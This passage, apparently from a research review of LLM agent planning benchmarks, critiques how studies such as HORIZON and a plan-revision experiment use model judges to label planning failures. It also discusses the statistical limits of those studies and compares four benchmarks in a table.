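The plans improved far more than the outcomes. If we treat reward as a success rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about one success for every six plans that became correct. Before revision, GPT-4o must have succeeded on at least 21% of tasks with a plan that the judge considered wrong. A plan's grade therefore poorly predicts whether the agent will succeed.

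One possible reason is that the judge rejects plans that would work. Another is that agents abandon bad plans once they see what the tools return. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* scores plan quality and adherence separately, which would help identify abandoned plans. The critique also used the same error categories as the grading, so the revisions may have improved the grades more than the plans.

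The gains in reward are small for a sample of 200 tasks. An increase of 0.07 is only about 1.4 standard errors if the runs are unpaired. But results improved after revision for all three models in both environments, so revision probably helped. The improvement doesn't show that the models plan well by themselves, because a stronger model had pointed out their mistakes.

A better test would give the same agent two plans of similar length for each task, one that the judge accepted and one that it rejected. The difference in success would show how much the judge's verdict matters, separately from the task's difficulty.

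### Whether the label "planning" identifies a cause

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that makes tasks longer in stages and uses a language model to sort the agents' failures into seven categories by cause. The researchers collected 3,132 runs of GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, of which 1,995 failed. "Planning error" was the most common category in all four domains, ranging from 37% of failures on operating systems to 95% with the robot.

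The study controls length more carefully than most benchmarks do. It defines length as the fewest actions that could complete the task, so an agent that repeats itself doesn't make the task longer. But a longer task doesn't necessarily require more lookahead. The researchers lengthened the website and robot tasks by joining separate tasks together. In one web task, the agent has to find out what customers think of a brush, how much the latest cancelled order cost and how much the latest pending order cost, and it can do these in any order.

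With the robot, GPT-5-mini's success fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41% at the next level. Two independent tasks, each with a 93% success rate, should both succeed 86% of the time, so joining them created extra difficulty. In one failed run, the robot tried to pick up a second cube while still holding the first. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, also found that success on subtasks doesn't reliably carry over to whole tasks.

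Task selection may exaggerate the decline on websites and operating systems. The researchers started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had passed in a baseline run, and some of those passes were probably lucky.

The planning label is too broad to separate planning from execution. Wang and colleagues define planning errors to include wrong actions taken under a good plan, such as commands with syntax errors. In the robot results, the model's whole output is a list of movements that the simulator carries out, so almost any failure will look like a planning error. For databases, the scaffold has a component that splits up each query, so a bad split may reflect the scaffold as much as the model.

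Even a narrower label wouldn't identify the cause. Suppose an agent buys the late flight to Lisbon and then can't afford the taxi. It may have failed to consider the taxi, forgotten the fare after looking it up, added the prices wrong, or entered the wrong flight number. A judge could reasonably call any of these a planning error, but each needs a different fix. The researchers note that a planning failure can stem from forgetting.

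Agreement on the labels for 40 failed runs was measured with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 between two human experts and 0.84 between the judge and one human. The judge isn't necessarily more accurate than a second expert, because it may share one person's interpretation of the categories. The sample is also small: if chance agreement is 40%, the 95% margins are about ±0.22 and ±0.15, so the two intervals overlap.

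Judges may be less reliable on the long runs that matter most here. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models find the first mistake in an agent's run, and their accuracy was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of runs. A rise in planning labels on longer tasks could therefore partly reflect worse judging. Where software can compute every valid route, as in PlanBench-XL, checking each action against those routes is safer.

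An evaluator could test the labels directly by restarting each failed run just before the labelled mistake and repairing only one thing. Some restarts would supply the correct next steps, and others would restore a forgotten fact. If the labels identify causes, the correct steps should help most in runs labelled as planning errors, and the restored facts should help most in runs labelled as memory failures.

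### The four benchmarks compared

In this table, "not reported" means that the paper's main text describes no such test.

| Question | YC-Bench | PlanBench-XL | Agent Planning Benchmark | HORIZON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a greedy or rule-based baseline? | Yes, but a weak one | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Who supplies the plan? | The model, within a routine set by the prompt | The model | The model, with a critic's help in some runs | The model, but the scaffold splits database queries |
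| Do agents also run with a known correct plan? | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Do the researchers edit or remove the reasoning trace? | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Do length and lookahead vary separately? | Not reported | No, longer routes increase both | Not reported | No, only length is controlled |
| How do the researchers identify planning failures? | From missed deadlines and the agent's notes | By checking calls against valid routes | With a model judge | With a model judge |
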